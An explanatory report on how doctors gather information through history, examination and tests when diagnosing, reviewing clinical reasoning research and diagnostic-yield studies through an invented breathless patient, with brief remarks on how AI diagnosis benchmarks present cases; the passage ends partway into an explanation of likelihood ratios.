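# The order of history, examination and tests in medical diagnosis, and what it means for testing AI systems

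## What doctors find out about a patient, and in what order

Medical diagnosis means finding out which disease or condition explains a person's health problem. A doctor usually starts from the patient's complaint, asks questions, examines the body and then decides which tests to order. What the doctor learns at each step affects what they look for next. Researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) on diagnosis often skip these steps by giving the system a finished case, including test results, and asking it to name the disease.

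Doctors distinguish symptoms, which the patient reports (such as breathlessness), from signs, which the doctor finds on examination (such as a crackling sound in the lungs). The Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine's *Communication of the Diagnosis* lists symptoms and signs as the two main elements that inform a diagnosis, with past illnesses, family and diet as further sources.

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report from a US scientific advisory body, describes diagnosis as a cycle. Clinicians gather information, interpret it and form a working diagnosis, then repeat these steps until they judge that they know enough. The working diagnosis may be a single condition, but at first it is more often a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. Clinicians can begin treatment before they are certain, as long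 as they are confident enough to choose the next step well, and the patient's response to treatment gives them new information.

### The clinical write-up

After seeing a new patient, doctors write up what they found under standard headings. The University of Washington's *Hospital Tutorial Write-ups*, a guide for medical students, goes through them in order.

The write-up opens with the patient's name, age and chief complaint, which is the problem that brought the patient in and how long it has lasted. The opening can also list up to four existing illnesses that are closely relevant to the complaint. It is meant to show the next reader the main problem at a glance.

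The history of present illness describes the patient's health just before the current problem began and how the problem has developed since. It includes anything from the patient's past, family or habits that bears directly on the problem, including the absence of a relevant condition. For example, if a patient has jaundice, the doctor notes here that no relative has had liver disease, but would leave that out of this part if the same patient had come with a suspected urinary infection.

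Past medical history covers earlier and continuing illnesses, operations and injuries. According to StatPearls, an online medical reference, doctors use it to understand the patient's risks, avoid unsafe treatments and choose suitable imaging. Doctors also ask about medicines and allergies to prevent drug interactions and allergic reactions. The list of medicines can also reveal illnesses that patients forget to mention or do not think of as illnesses. Someone who reports no medical problems but takes benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, may well have been diagnosed with anxiety.

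Family history reveals inherited risks, such as heart disease at a young age. Social history covers work, home, money and support. Many write-ups also include tobacco, alcohol and drugs here, though the University of Washington puts those under a separate heading. Travel is often included here too, and a doctor who does not ask about it can miss a serious infection. The last part of the interview is the review of systems, in which the doctor goes through the organ systems and asks about symptoms the patient has not yet mentioned. If an answer is relevant to the complaint, the doctor moves it to the history of present illness.

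The University of Washington calls all of that subjective information because it comes from the patient, the family or caregivers. The physical examination begins the objective part. It starts with general appearance and the vital signs (blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate, temperature and, where available, oxygen saturation), then goes through the body system by system. Students must record only what they see, hear or feel. For example, they should write that the lower right chest sounds dull when tapped and crackles when the patient breathes in, rather than "findings consistent with pneumonia". Doctors use the examination to find evidence for or against the conditions on the differential. The National Academies point out that there is no agreed checklist for it. Even so, a careful examination can spare the patient unnecessary tests.

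Laboratory tests and imaging follow the examination. To choose a test and interpret its result, a doctor needs to understand the patient's history and have some idea of how likely the disease is before the test.

The doctor explains their reasoning in the assessment, which follows a summary of one or two sentences. It lists three to five possible causes, with the findings that support or count against each. The University of Washington advises students against using the phrases "rules in" and "rules out" here, because history and examination rarely settle the diagnosis on their own. The write-up ends with a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up.

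Pangholi, Kagoya and colleagues (2024) write in *Improving Clerkship to Enhance Patients’ Quality of care (ICEPACQ)* that one part of the sequence guides the next. They reviewed 612 patient files from the gynaecology ward of a Ugandan referral hospital and found no complete write-ups. Social history was missing from 83.5% of the files, past medical history from 71%, and vital signs from about 20%. This was one busy ward, and staff may have asked questions without recording the answers. Still, real records have gaps, and some parts are missing more often than others.

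The history of present illness is an edited version of the patient's story, and the write-up as a whole doesn't record events minute by minute. Students learn to ask their questions in the order of the headings, but StatPearls describes experienced clinicians as following a more natural conversation. In emergency departments, doctors often question and examine the patient at the same time, according to *Performing a Complaint-Directed History and Physical Examination* (2008), a teaching text from the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine (SAEM).

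### Four categories, and one patient

A dozen headings are too many for some purposes. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups them into four categories, citing Lynn Bickley's textbook of physical examination, *Bates' Guide*, in support. The paper introduces MINT, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems) for diagnosis. MINT tests language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. To build it, the researchers had a language model cut written cases into pieces and give each piece one of 13 labels, such as "chief complaint" or "laboratory results". The four categories are groups of these labels.

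An invented example shows how the sorting works. A 62-year-old woman with known heart failure, meaning her heart pumps too weakly for her body's needs, has been breathless for two days. She had a hip replaced three weeks ago. Her pulse is 108 beats a minute, which is fast for an adult at rest. The doctor examines her legs and finds that one calf is swollen and tender, which she had not mentioned.

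| Category | Parts of the write-up | The breathless patient |
|---|---|---|
| Patient background | Age, sex, occupation; social history; family history | Woman, aged 62 |
| Clinical presentation | Chief complaint; history of present illness; vital signs; physical examination | Breathless for two days; pulse 108; one calf swollen and tender |
| Medical context | Past illnesses and operations; medicines | Heart failure; hip replacement three weeks ago |
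| Diagnostic evidence | Laboratory results; imaging; pathology | Nothing yet |

The assessment has no row, because it consists of reasoning about the findings and adds none of its own.

The categories sort information by subject and are a poor guide to when a doctor learns it. The calf finding belongs to the clinical presentation, along with the breathlessness, but the doctor makes it after hearing about the heart failure and the hip. Releasing this case one category at a time, in the order of the table, would reveal the calf finding before the heart failure, which is the reverse of an ordinary consultation. The heart failure might even come before the complaint, since a colleague would probably introduce the patient as "a 62-year-old woman with heart failure who has been breathless for two days".

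Where the hip replacement appears in the write-up also depends partly on what the doctor already suspects, though its category stays the same. A doctor who thinks it may be related to the breathlessness will put it in the history of present illness, while one who assumes that the patient's heart failure has flared up may leave it in the list of past operations. The doctor also has to pay attention to her calf, because the University of Washington's teaching table lists heart failure as a cause of swelling in both legs, and only one of hers is swollen.

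Some of the borders between categories are conventions. Fang and colleagues count oxygen saturation as a vital sign, and so as presentation, but they label an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) as a diagnostic test, although a nurse can take both readings at the bedside in a few minutes. Their list has no label for allergies or the review of systems, but it has one for "other clinical information", which doesn't clearly belong to any one of the four categories.

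### When the order changes

When a stable patient has a new complaint, doctors usually take a history first, then examine the patient, then run tests. The National Academies say that clinicians can obtain diagnostic information in different orders, and several common situations call for departing from the usual one.

Resuscitation departs most drastically from the usual order, because staff first aim to keep the patient alive, which gives them time to make a diagnosis. Resuscitation Council UK's *The ABCDE Approach* (2015, updated 2024) takes staff through airway, breathing, circulation, disability (chiefly the level of consciousness) and exposure of the body. They treat any threat to life before moving to the next step. A first look takes about 30 seconds. Staff attach monitors early and draw blood for testing as soon as they put a line into a vein. They take a full history, read the patient's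 notes and review the results of laboratory tests and scans only after completing all five steps.

Even then, a small part of the history may have to come first. For low blood pressure, the council advises giving 500 millilitres of fluid quickly, but a smaller amount, such as 250, to a patient with known heart failure. If the 62-year-old woman arrived collapsed, staff would need to check for a history of heart failure long before they asked about her family or job.

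SAEM describes a case in which the doctor relies almost entirely on the examination. A man has a stab wound to the right side of his chest, a blood pressure of 70/40, air under the skin, and faint breath sounds on the right. The doctor suspects a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air squeezes the lung and heart, and puts in a needle to release the air before interviewing him.

Most emergency patients are much less ill, and for them the change begins at triage, where a nurse decides how urgently each person needs to be seen. The triage form commonly lists the complaint, past history, medicines, allergies and vital signs. A doctor who reads it has part of the presentation and part of the medical context before meeting the patient, though SAEM tells students to check all of it with the patient.

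Test results may also be ready when a doctor first sees the patient. Lee, Cash and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Care Initiation Model on Emergency Department Orders and Operational Metrics*, studied a Boston emergency department where, from noon to midnight on weekdays, a physician assistant briefly screened people in the waiting room and ordered blood and urine tests. In one month, 1,191 patients who needed laboratory tests arrived during those hours without an ambulance, and 811 of them were screened this way. They spent an average of 3.2 hours in the waiting room, long enough for many blood results to come back before a doctor in the treatment area had taken their history.

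In some emergency departments, nurses order X-rays under a protocol. The review *Exploring the implementation of nurses' advanced competencies in emergency departments* includes a study in which the medical team judged more than 95% of the nurses' X-ray requests adequate. It also covers triage nurses who use the Ottawa Ankle Rules, which are based on where an injured ankle hurts when pressed and whether the patient can walk on it. So nurses who order tests at triage still take a history and examine the patient first, but only with a few questions and a quick look. The full history and examination come later.

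Early testing need not mean more testing. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of laboratory tests after adjusting for differences between patients. *Advanced triage protocols in the emergency department*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, also found no significant difference in the five trials that reported on this, which included 2,270 patients. The odds ratio was 0.94, with a range of uncertainty from 0.64 to 1.38, so a fair-sized effect in either direction remains possible.

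Screening reverses this order. A scan can show a blocked coronary artery in someone who has no symptoms, and the doctor then takes a history and examines the patient. Incidental findings reverse the order by accident. For example, a chest scan for breathlessness might also show a small lump in the lung, and the doctor then goes back to ask about smoking and weight loss.

When a patient already has a full record, the doctor may read it before the interview. Someone with long-standing heart failure, for example, is likely to have years of blood tests, heart scans and prescriptions on file. The first part of the interview is then often spent checking that the recorded history is correct. Some doctors also now go straight to tests instead of starting at the bedside. The National Academies quote a complaint from Abraham Verghese and colleagues that the growth of imaging and laboratory testing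 has "inverted the diagnostic paradigm" in this way.

### From patients to written cases

Most tests of diagnostic skill, for both students and AI, use vignettes, which are short written cases for teaching or testing. The National Board of Medical Examiners' guide for question writers, available on the website of UCNS, a certifying body for neurology subspecialties, includes a template: age and gender, place of care, symptoms, their duration, history, physical findings, test results, and then any first treatment and what followed. Writers may leave parts out but must keep the order. One sample case closely resembles the patient used as an example throughout this report. A 47-year-old woman comes in with shortness of breath and pain in her left leg the day after a ten-hour flight, and the examination finds that her left calf is more than two centimetres larger than her right. The underlying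 condition is a blood clot in the veins.

Exam vignettes are tidier than real cases, and the files from the Ugandan ward would make bad exam questions. The guide tells writers to include every relevant fact and warns against following real cases too closely, because they often have atypical features.

Even when a question supplies all the information, part of the difficulty is picking out what matters. The guide gives results for one question about kidney disease in children, which examiners set in three forms. Among the weakest fifth of students, 90% answered correctly with no vignette, 82% with a short vignette and 66% with a longer one. Among the strongest fifth, 98 or 99% answered correctly in all three forms.

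Exam writers also use a format that reveals the case in stages. In the guide's example, a woman has a hot, swollen knee, and students must first choose the next step, which is to draw fluid from the joint. In the second part, they are told that the fluid has been drawn and what it looks like, and must choose which test to run on it. Even a student who chose a blood count in the first part therefore continues as if they had chosen correctly.

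Researchers present test cases to AI systems in three broad ways. In a full-case test, the AI receives all the findings at once, so it reads about a patient's breathlessness and swollen calf together. In a staged test, the AI receives the findings in a sequence set by the tester, who decides when to reveal the swollen calf. In an information-seeking test, the AI receives only the findings it requests, so it won't learn about the calf unless it asks to examine the legs.

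## How the history and examination produce a short list of diagnoses

The breathless woman has not mentioned her calf, so the doctor will learn about it only by looking at her legs. Nobody has time to ask every question and examine every part of the body. Doctors think of a few possible diagnoses almost at once and use them to choose their next questions. Medical schools long taught students to take a thorough history and do a thorough examination before listing possible diagnoses. Scherger, Gordon and colleagues (1980), in *Comparison of Diagnostic Methods of Family Practice and Internal Medicine Residents*, describe this as the usual teaching of their time and add that practising doctors rarely work that way.

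### How soon the first ideas appear

Research groups at Michigan State University and at McMaster University in Canada began watching doctors closely in the early 1970s. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) reviews three decades of this work. The Michigan researchers asked experienced doctors and students to think aloud while seeing standardised patients, people trained to present the same illness in the same way each time. Their project led to the book *Medical Problem Solving* (1978) by Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka. The McMaster group filmed similar consultations, then played the tape back and asked the doctors what they had been thinking.

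Both groups found that the doctors had several diagnoses in mind within a few minutes of meeting the patient, and then looked for findings that would support or exclude them. Researchers call this the hypothetico-deductive method. In a University of Oxford (2013) podcast, a speaker describing what appears to be the Michigan study says that all the doctors had three to five hypotheses within seconds or minutes. Scherger and colleagues cite Elstein's finding that doctors usually consider no more than five at a time.

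Most early studies looked at specialists, who might not reason like other doctors. *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice* (Barrows, Norman and colleagues, 1982) therefore studied 18 family physicians and 19 general internists (non-surgical doctors for adults), chosen at random. The doctors saw simulated patients with one of four problems, in an ordinary practice setting. The researchers observed 62 consultations, then reviewed the recordings and transcripts with the doctors. The doctors consistently formed several hypotheses early on and asked questions to help them choose between these, rather than working through a routine set of questions and thinking about the diagnosis at the end. Those who thought of the right disease early were more likely to finish with the right diagnosis.

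The chief complaint alone often suggests the correct diagnosis. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) covers 119 primary care consultations. In 78% of them, the doctor thought of the correct diagnosis on hearing the complaint, and in another 16% the rest of the history suggested it. The examination and rapid laboratory tests added few correct diagnoses, but they helped doctors eliminate wrong ones. The 78% is less impressive than it sounds, because a doctor who considers four or five diagnoses needs only one of them to be right.

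A hypothesis helps a doctor choose questions because it predicts further findings. The review *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* explains that a doctor can work out what else ought to be present if a given diagnosis is true, and then check for it. A finding that two diseases both predict does little to separate them, however easy it is to check. The best questions are those to which the candidates predict different answers. (The likelihood ratio, which the next section explains, puts a number on how much an answer helps.)

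Doctors with lists of similar length can still examine patients very differently. Scherger and colleagues sent five written cases to final-year trainees, and 23 in internal medicine and 22 in family practice replied. Each case included a history, and the trainees listed between three and six diagnoses on average, depending on the case. The two groups' lists didn't differ significantly in length, but the internal medicine trainees chose an average of 36.5 of 52 physical examination items, while the family practice trainees chose 22.7. The gap nearly closed for a man with fatigue, weight loss and symptoms in several parts of the body, for whom both groups chose almost every item. When a complaint doesn't point to any one organ, doctors have less reason to skip parts of the examination.

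Some doctors think this account overcomplicates ordinary practice. McCormick (1986), in *Diagnosis the need for demystification*, argues that most diagnosis is straightforward and does not depend on imaginative hypotheses. For example, a doctor looks at a sore throat, or examines a lump in the groin before taking a long history. This fairly describes complaints whose cause the doctor can see or feel, but not breathlessness, because diseases of the heart, lungs and blood can all cause it and the patient's account may fit several of them. McCormick also says doctors usually identify the probable disease within minutes and then confirm it by selective examination or simple tests, which is close to what Elstein and Barrows observed.

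### Three candidates for the breathless patient

Suppose the doctor knows about the breathless woman's heart failure and recent hip replacement but has not yet looked at her legs. Three diagnoses would come to mind quickly. Her heart failure may have worsened, and fluid is collecting in her lungs. She may have pneumonia, an infection of the lungs. Or she may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs, usually from a leg vein. Many doctors would put heart failure first, because she already has it and it often flares up. Her pulse of 108 does little to narrow the list, since all three can make the heart beat faster.

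The table shows one useful step for separating each pair.

| Pair | Question or examination | What the finding suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure or pulmonary embolism | Compare the two legs | Heart failure tends to make both legs swell; a clot in a leg vein usually affects one |
| Heart failure or pneumonia | Ask about fever and coloured phlegm | Both suggest pneumonia; heart failure alone does not usually cause either |
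| Pneumonia or pulmonary embolism | Tap and listen to the chest | Pneumonia often causes dullness and crackles in one area; with an embolism, the chest may sound normal |

None of these steps is decisive. Older people can have pneumonia without a fever, and a small patch of infection may be impossible to hear. Other obvious questions separate only some pairs of diagnoses. Pain on breathing in can come from either pneumonia or an embolism, so asking about it does little to separate those two, though the pain would count somewhat against heart failure.

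A doctor who suspects heart failure or an embolism has a reason to look at her legs. A doctor who suspects heart failure but has not thought of a clot may still check her ankles for fluid and notice that only one leg is swollen. A doctor thinking only of pneumonia has less reason to look below the chest and could miss the swelling.

Once the doctor finds the swollen, tender calf, pulmonary embolism moves to the top of the list. A clot in the leg would explain the swelling and tenderness, and a piece of it lodged in the lungs would explain the breathlessness and fast pulse. Recent hip surgery makes both more likely. Heart failure and pneumonia could still explain the breathlessness, but neither accounts for swelling in one calf. They stay on the list because she could have two conditions at once, and people with heart failure are more prone to clots.

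The calf may also have nothing to do with a clot. *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975) describes a patient whose history suggested a clot in a deep leg vein. On examination, the doctor found an inflamed vein near the surface and an arthritic knee. The breathless woman's doctor would now ask which hip the surgeons replaced, because an operated leg can stay swollen for weeks. The doctor would also ask whether she has had a clot before, whether she has coughed up blood, and whether she took medicine to prevent clots after the operation. The doctor might not have asked any of these questions without considering an embolism first.

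### Scripts, summaries and recognition

The early studies showed that doctors form hypotheses within minutes, but not where the hypotheses come from. One proposal is that doctors remember diseases as illness scripts, which are story-like accounts of a typical case. A script for pulmonary embolism might begin with a patient who has had surgery or spent days in bed. A clot forms in a leg vein, perhaps making the calf swell, then travels to the lungs and makes the patient breathless. A doctor who hears about the hip replacement and the breathlessness can match them to the beginning and end of this script, then check for signs of a clot in the leg.

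Henk Schmidt, Geoffrey Norman and Henny Boshuizen (1990) made scripts one stage in a theory of how doctors develop. According to Norman, the theory holds that students first reason from the mechanisms of disease, then form scripts, and later also draw on individual patients they remember. A student at the first stage would have to work out why a blocked artery in the lung makes the heart race, a step that a doctor with a script can skip. The 1990 paper left open how much each kind of knowledge contributes to an expert's diagnosis, and whether doctors switch between them depending on the case.

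Other researchers have proposed different forms of stored knowledge. Experts may have something like a mental table of how often each symptom occurs in each disease, and combine the probabilities. Or they may use decision trees that start with a complaint such as fatigue and branch towards particular diagnoses.

To match a patient to any of these, the doctor has to pick out what matters from a long and untidy story. The doctor does this in the write-up's summary of one or two sentences, which teachers call the problem representation. Georges Bordage studied the language that doctors and students use for it, especially what he called semantic qualifiers. These are standard terms, usually in opposed pairs, such as acute or chronic, and large joint or small joint. A beginner might say that the patient has had trouble breathing since Tuesday, has a sore leg and had an operation last month. A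 more experienced doctor might say that "a 62-year-old woman with chronic heart failure has acute breathlessness and a tender swelling of one calf three weeks after hip replacement". Terms like "acute" and "one calf" are easier to compare with textbooks and scripts.

Bordage graded such descriptions at four levels. At the lowest level, the speaker gives a few unconnected features, and at the second, many features in no order. At the third, the speaker connects the features clearly, using many qualifiers, and at the highest, the speaker gives a fast and correct summary. Higher levels go with more accurate diagnosis. But Norman reports that when researchers taught one group to use more qualifiers, the group did so and diagnosed no more accurately than the others. A good summary may therefore be a sign that the doctor has understood the case, and copying its style may not produce that understanding.

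Doctors also recognise diseases by their similarity to cases they have already seen, often without noticing. In experiments on skin disease that Norman reviews, similarity to an earlier example raised trainee doctors' accuracy by about 40%. But similarity can also mislead, as it did in another experiment where trainees first studied heart tracings, each with a short description of the patient. Half saw a heart attack in a 55-year-old banker, and the other half saw it in an 80-year-old woman. Later, everyone saw an ambiguous tracing from a different condition, with the patient described as a 55-year-old banker. Trainees who had seen the banker's heart attack were right 23% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Being a banker has no bearing on the tracing, so the trainees probably didn't realise that the description had influenced them.

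Norman also describes an observational study in which diagnostic success was ten times greater with pattern recognition, and five times greater with decision trees, than with hypothesis testing. It is unclear whether recognition caused the greater success, because people may recognise the pattern in cases they already know well and fall back on testing hypotheses when they are stuck.

Experiments show smaller differences. Researchers trained medical students to diagnose skin conditions, then told some to go by overall resemblance and others to identify the features carefully before deciding. The two groups were equally accurate. In a later study, students who started with resemblance and then checked the features systematically were about 10% more accurate. This fits *How expert clinicians intuitively recognize a medical diagnosis*, which attributes the first list of hypotheses to intuition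 and the testing of each one to analysis. Teachers now present intuition and analysis as complementary. I.M. Matters' *Optimizing clinical reasoning during the diagnostic process* (2025) reports on a session for doctors where the speaker called both essential to medical decisions.

A doctor might think the breathless woman has heart failure by recognition alone, perhaps because she resembles a patient from last week. The doctor would then check deliberately and find the hip operation and the problem with her calf, which heart failure doesn't explain.

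### How experts differ from novices

The first researchers did not find what they had hoped for, a way of reasoning that experts had mastered and schools could teach. *Clinical problem-solving by medical students* (Neufeld, Norman and colleagues, 1981) compared students from three classes with practising doctors, and also observed 22 students every year from before their clinical training until their first year after graduation. Each person examined a simulated patient and then explained their thinking while watching a tape of the examination. More advanced students reached better diagnoses, but most measures of how participants reasoned were unrelated to their level of training. The exception was a score for the content of their hypotheses, which rose with training and was associated with better results.

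In Norman's summary of the same finding, experts had better hypotheses than novices but did not have more of them or think of them sooner. Barrows and colleagues found, however, that speed mattered among practising doctors, so it may help explain why one doctor does better than another on a case, even if it does not separate doctors from students.

Performance on one case also poorly predicted performance on the next. Elstein called this content specificity. Norman gives typical correlations between cases of 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 would mean that the same people always did best. A doctor who quickly spots an embolism may struggle with kidney disease, which suggests that diagnosis does not depend mainly on a general skill.

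In the 1980s, researchers looked for an explanation in memory, borrowing from studies of chess. After seeing a mid-game position for five seconds, chess experts can typically place about 80% of the pieces correctly from memory. Researchers expected experienced doctors to remember more of a case than students do, but mostly found that they don't. One reason is that a chess player needs to keep track of every piece, while a doctor gains little from remembering irrelevant findings. For the same reason, thoroughness in gathering data is a poor measure of expertise. Kidney specialists are a partial exception, since they have to interpret many related laboratory values together, and some studies found that they remember these values better than novices do.

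Experts are more selective with the data than novices and draw more conclusions from it. They usually mention less basic science than students do when explaining a case, but they still know it. With very difficult kidney cases, specialists used far more basic science than novices and were much more successful. Learning the mechanisms of disease can also help beginners remember what they have studied. In one experiment, people who had learned why a disease causes its symptoms diagnosed better a week later than people who had learned how often each symptom occurs, though the two groups had done equally well at first.

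Later research has cast doubt on a popular claim, reported by Vimla Patel and Guy Groen, that experts reason forward from the findings to a diagnosis, while novices start with a diagnosis and look for findings that fit it. Other researchers pointed out that people who already know the answer will naturally explain it in forward order. When an experiment assigned students to reason in one direction or the other on heart tracings, the best results came from a combination that began with a diagnosis and worked backward.

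Norman concludes that experts rely on many kinds of knowledge at once and that students gain most from practice on many varied cases, with feedback. The speaker quoted in I.M. Matters says instead that errors come mainly from how doctors combine information, and less from gaps in their knowledge. The two views are partly compatible, because a doctor may know all about embolism and still fail to connect it with a hip operation. But content specificity is hard to explain if combining information is a general skill. Content specificity also means that an examiner cannot judge a doctor from one or two cases, even by studying the doctor's reasoning closely. Norman recommends using many short problems, scored by whether the answer is right.

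Short problems may not test how well a learner gathers information, though. Mathieu Nendaz, an internist in Geneva, and colleagues point out that a complete written case does not require the learner to decide what to find out next. They cite research in which skill in gathering data, interpreting it and reaching a diagnosis were only weakly correlated. A learner who can name the breathless woman's disease from a full description might not have thought to check her legs.

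### How much each step contributes

Medical teachers often say that a careful history gives the diagnosis 80% of the time. *A is for aphorism* traces the saying to Hampton and colleagues. *A History of Patient History-Taking* (Zander, 2022) starts earlier, with the British physician Robert Platt. Platt wrote down a diagnosis for each of 100 patients after the history, after the examination and after tests, and published the results in 1947. The diagnosis after the history was the same as the final one in 68 patients and "substantially correct" in six more.

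Hampton and colleagues used a similar method in a general medical outpatient clinic. The doctors first read the letter from the patient's general practitioner. After taking the history, they wrote down up to three diagnoses and divided ten points between them according to their confidence, with "don't know" as another option. They did this again after the examination. Two months later, the researchers compared these diagnoses with the one in the patient's records. The diagnosis after the history matched the final one for 66 of the 80 patients (82.5%). The final diagnosis came from the examination in seven patients and from laboratory tests in another seven.

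Later studies of the same kind gave similar figures. *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?* (Benseñor, 2003) collects several, including a 1992 American study by Peterson and colleagues, and adds unpublished results from Brazil. Roshan and Rao's *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000) covers 100 patients in India, two of whom the researchers left out because they never received a firm diagnosis.

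| Study | History | Examination | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hampton and colleagues, 80 patients | 82.5% | 8.75% | 8.75% |
| Peterson and colleagues, 80 patients | 76% | 12% | 11% |
| Roshan and Rao, 98 patients | 78.6% | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| Benseñor, Brazil | 77.8% | 10% | 10% |

In the largest study, of 630 patients around 1980, Gerald Sandler found a lower figure. He judged the history decisive in 56% of patients, with large differences between complaints. Zander's average of six studies, including Sandler's, is 75.9%. It weights the studies equally, although Sandler's contains more than half of the patients. Weighting them by size lowers the average to about 66%.

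The doctors in Hampton's study had read the referral letter before they met the patient, and in 37 of the 80 cases the GP's original diagnosis never changed. GPs examine patients and order tests too, so some of the 82.5% credited to the history belongs to the GP's earlier examination. The 37 cases include four patients for whom neither the GP nor the clinic ever found a diagnosis. The paper seems to have counted these four as successes for the history, since its three groups add up to all 80 patients.

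The history's share of diagnoses also depended on which patients were included. Hampton and colleagues left out 40 people referred for high blood pressure, because their GPs had already diagnosed it by measuring it. That was reasonable for a study of undiagnosed problems, but counting those 40 as diagnoses from examination would have reduced the history's share from 82.5% to 55%. Benseñor similarly excluded skin diseases, which doctors diagnose largely by looking, and diseases found by screening.

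Both studies also judged the first diagnosis against a final one that may not have been independent of it. Platt made both diagnoses, and Hampton's study took the final diagnosis from the clinic's own records. A doctor who settles on an idea early may order tests that suit it and never discover that it was wrong. Agreement between the first and last diagnosis would then partly reflect the doctor's consistency. The history is still important, but 80% looks more like a favourable result from selected patients than a general rule.

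### Suggesting a diagnosis and confirming it

These studies credited the history with the diagnosis whenever it suggested the right disease, even if the doctor needed a test to be sure. One of Hampton's doctors gave a peptic ulcer all ten points after the history and then ordered an X-ray, which showed the ulcer. The X-ray got no credit because it didn't change the diagnosis. In the American study by Peterson and colleagues, the doctors' average confidence in the correct diagnosis was 7.1 out of ten after the history, 8.2 after the examination and 9.3 after laboratory tests.

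Because the history came first, it also got the credit when a later step would have suggested the same disease. The breathless woman's recent operation might make the doctor think of a clot before looking at her legs, and a Hampton-style study would then record the diagnosis as made from the history. If the doctor had seen her calf first, the examination would have got the credit. Either way, the doctor would need a test to confirm the embolism, because the usual treatment, medicine that prevents clotting, can cause serious bleeding.

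Tests affected decisions about care more than they affected diagnoses. After the history, Hampton's doctors correctly diagnosed 66 of the 80 patients and correctly predicted what 60 would need. Test results changed the diagnosis in seven patients and the plan in 14. For six of those 14, the results allowed the clinic to send the patient back to the GP instead of continuing to see them. The doctors ordered an average of about 5.5 tests per patient whether they were confident of the diagnosis or very unsure, so many of the tests had little to do with resolving doubt.

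*Utility of clinical examination in the diagnosis of emergency department patients* (Paley, Zornitzki and Cohen, 2011) examined whether modern tests have made the history less important since 1975. HealthExec's *AIM*, a trade-press account, describes the design. A senior trainee at an Israeli hospital assessed 442 adults admitted from the emergency department with general medical problems. She took a history, examined them and read their old records and the results of basic tests such as blood counts, heart tracings and chest X-rays. She then recorded a diagnosis and the sources that had helped her most. An experienced hospital physician did the same separately. The trainee's diagnosis matched the final diagnosis, made at least a month after the patient went home, in 80.1% of cases, and the physician's matched it in 84.4%.

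The doctors said the history alone had been the key in about 20% of cases, and the history together with the examination in another 40%. They had relied on the history and basic tests, with or without the examination, in a further 33%. The examination alone was enough in only about 1% (Nafziger, 2011, *Do tried-and-true methods trump imaging in the ER?*). Few patients had a CT scan, which combines many X-rays into a detailed picture, and the doctors found it useful in about a third of those who did.

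Paley's 20% for the history alone and Hampton's 82.5% measure different things. Hampton's doctors gave a diagnosis before they had any more information, and the researchers later checked whether it was right. Paley's doctors had all the information and said which parts they had relied on. People are not very good at judging what they relied on, as the trainees misled by the banker suggest. Still, Paley's figure is a better guide to how often a hospital doctor would feel able to stop after the history.

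The study has other weaknesses. The Hospitalist notes that it took place in one hospital, with only one trainee, and that the researchers did not report the types of diagnosis. Melvin Cheitlin, a cardiologist whom Nafziger quotes, said the high accuracy would be less exciting if most patients had conditions such as asthma or urinary infections.

*Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* cites a study of 243 patients with chest symptoms, in which the diagnosis was correct after the history in 41%. This figure is among the lowest, but it may be the most relevant to a breathless patient. At the high end, Zander reports 88% for 115 patients at a clinic for eye problems related to the nervous system. The German review *Medical history taking and clinical examination in emergency and intensive care medicine* accepts the figures of around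 80% for most patients who are stable, awake and able to talk, but warns that they apply poorly to emergency patients, who may be unable to answer questions and may need treatment within minutes. Hampton and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own results.

The examination is mainly useful for certain patients, although it looks least useful in these averages. In the chest study, it did not improve accuracy overall. In Hampton's clinic, all six patients whose diagnosis changed after the examination had diseases of the heart or blood vessels. The examination also changed how confident the doctors were in their diagnoses of 25 patients. One doctor, dividing ten points among possible diagnoses, gave all ten to a heart attack after the history, then reduced it to seven after the examination and gave two to pulmonary embolism.

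Examination findings may matter more often among people ill enough to be in hospital. *Physical examination in the care of medical inpatients* describes a doctor's review of 100 patients admitted to one hospital service over 28 days. About one in four had a physical finding that was pivotal to the diagnosis, according to Oyedokun, Adeloye and Balogun (2016), in *Clinical history-taking and physical examination in medical practice in Africa*. Datta (2021), in *Clinical Skill*, cites a collection of cases in which a poor examination had led to errors. Doctors missed or delayed the diagnosis in 76% of them. Because the collection contains only cases that went wrong, it cannot show how often poor examinations lead to errors.

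For most physical findings, two examiners agree about as well as two radiologists checking the same head scan for signs of pressure on the brain, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. Even so, doctors sometimes distrust the examination because two of them can disagree about what they see or hear.

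## When to order a test, and what its result means

The two main tests for a suspected clot in the lungs are a blood test for D-dimer, a protein fragment that appears when the body breaks down a clot, and a CT scan of the lung arteries, which can show the clot itself. The blood test is cheap and nearly harmless, but many other conditions also raise D-dimer. The scan is much more reliable but exposes the patient to radiation. Which test the breathless woman needs depends on how likely a lung clot is before testing, and examining her legs changes that estimate.

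### From a result to a probability

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Suppose a D-dimer test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 40%. Of 100 people with an embolism, 95 will test positive and 5 negative. Of 100 people without one, 60 will test positive and 40 negative.

The patient wants to know how likely she is to have an embolism now that her result is back, and neither figure gives that probability. To work it out, the doctor needs the likelihood ratio, which is how common the result is among people with the disease divided by how common it is among people without it.

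- Positive result: sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.95 ÷ 0.60 = 1.58
- Negative result: (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity = 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 0.125

The likelihood ratio multiplies odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. In this form, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is short:

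posttest odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

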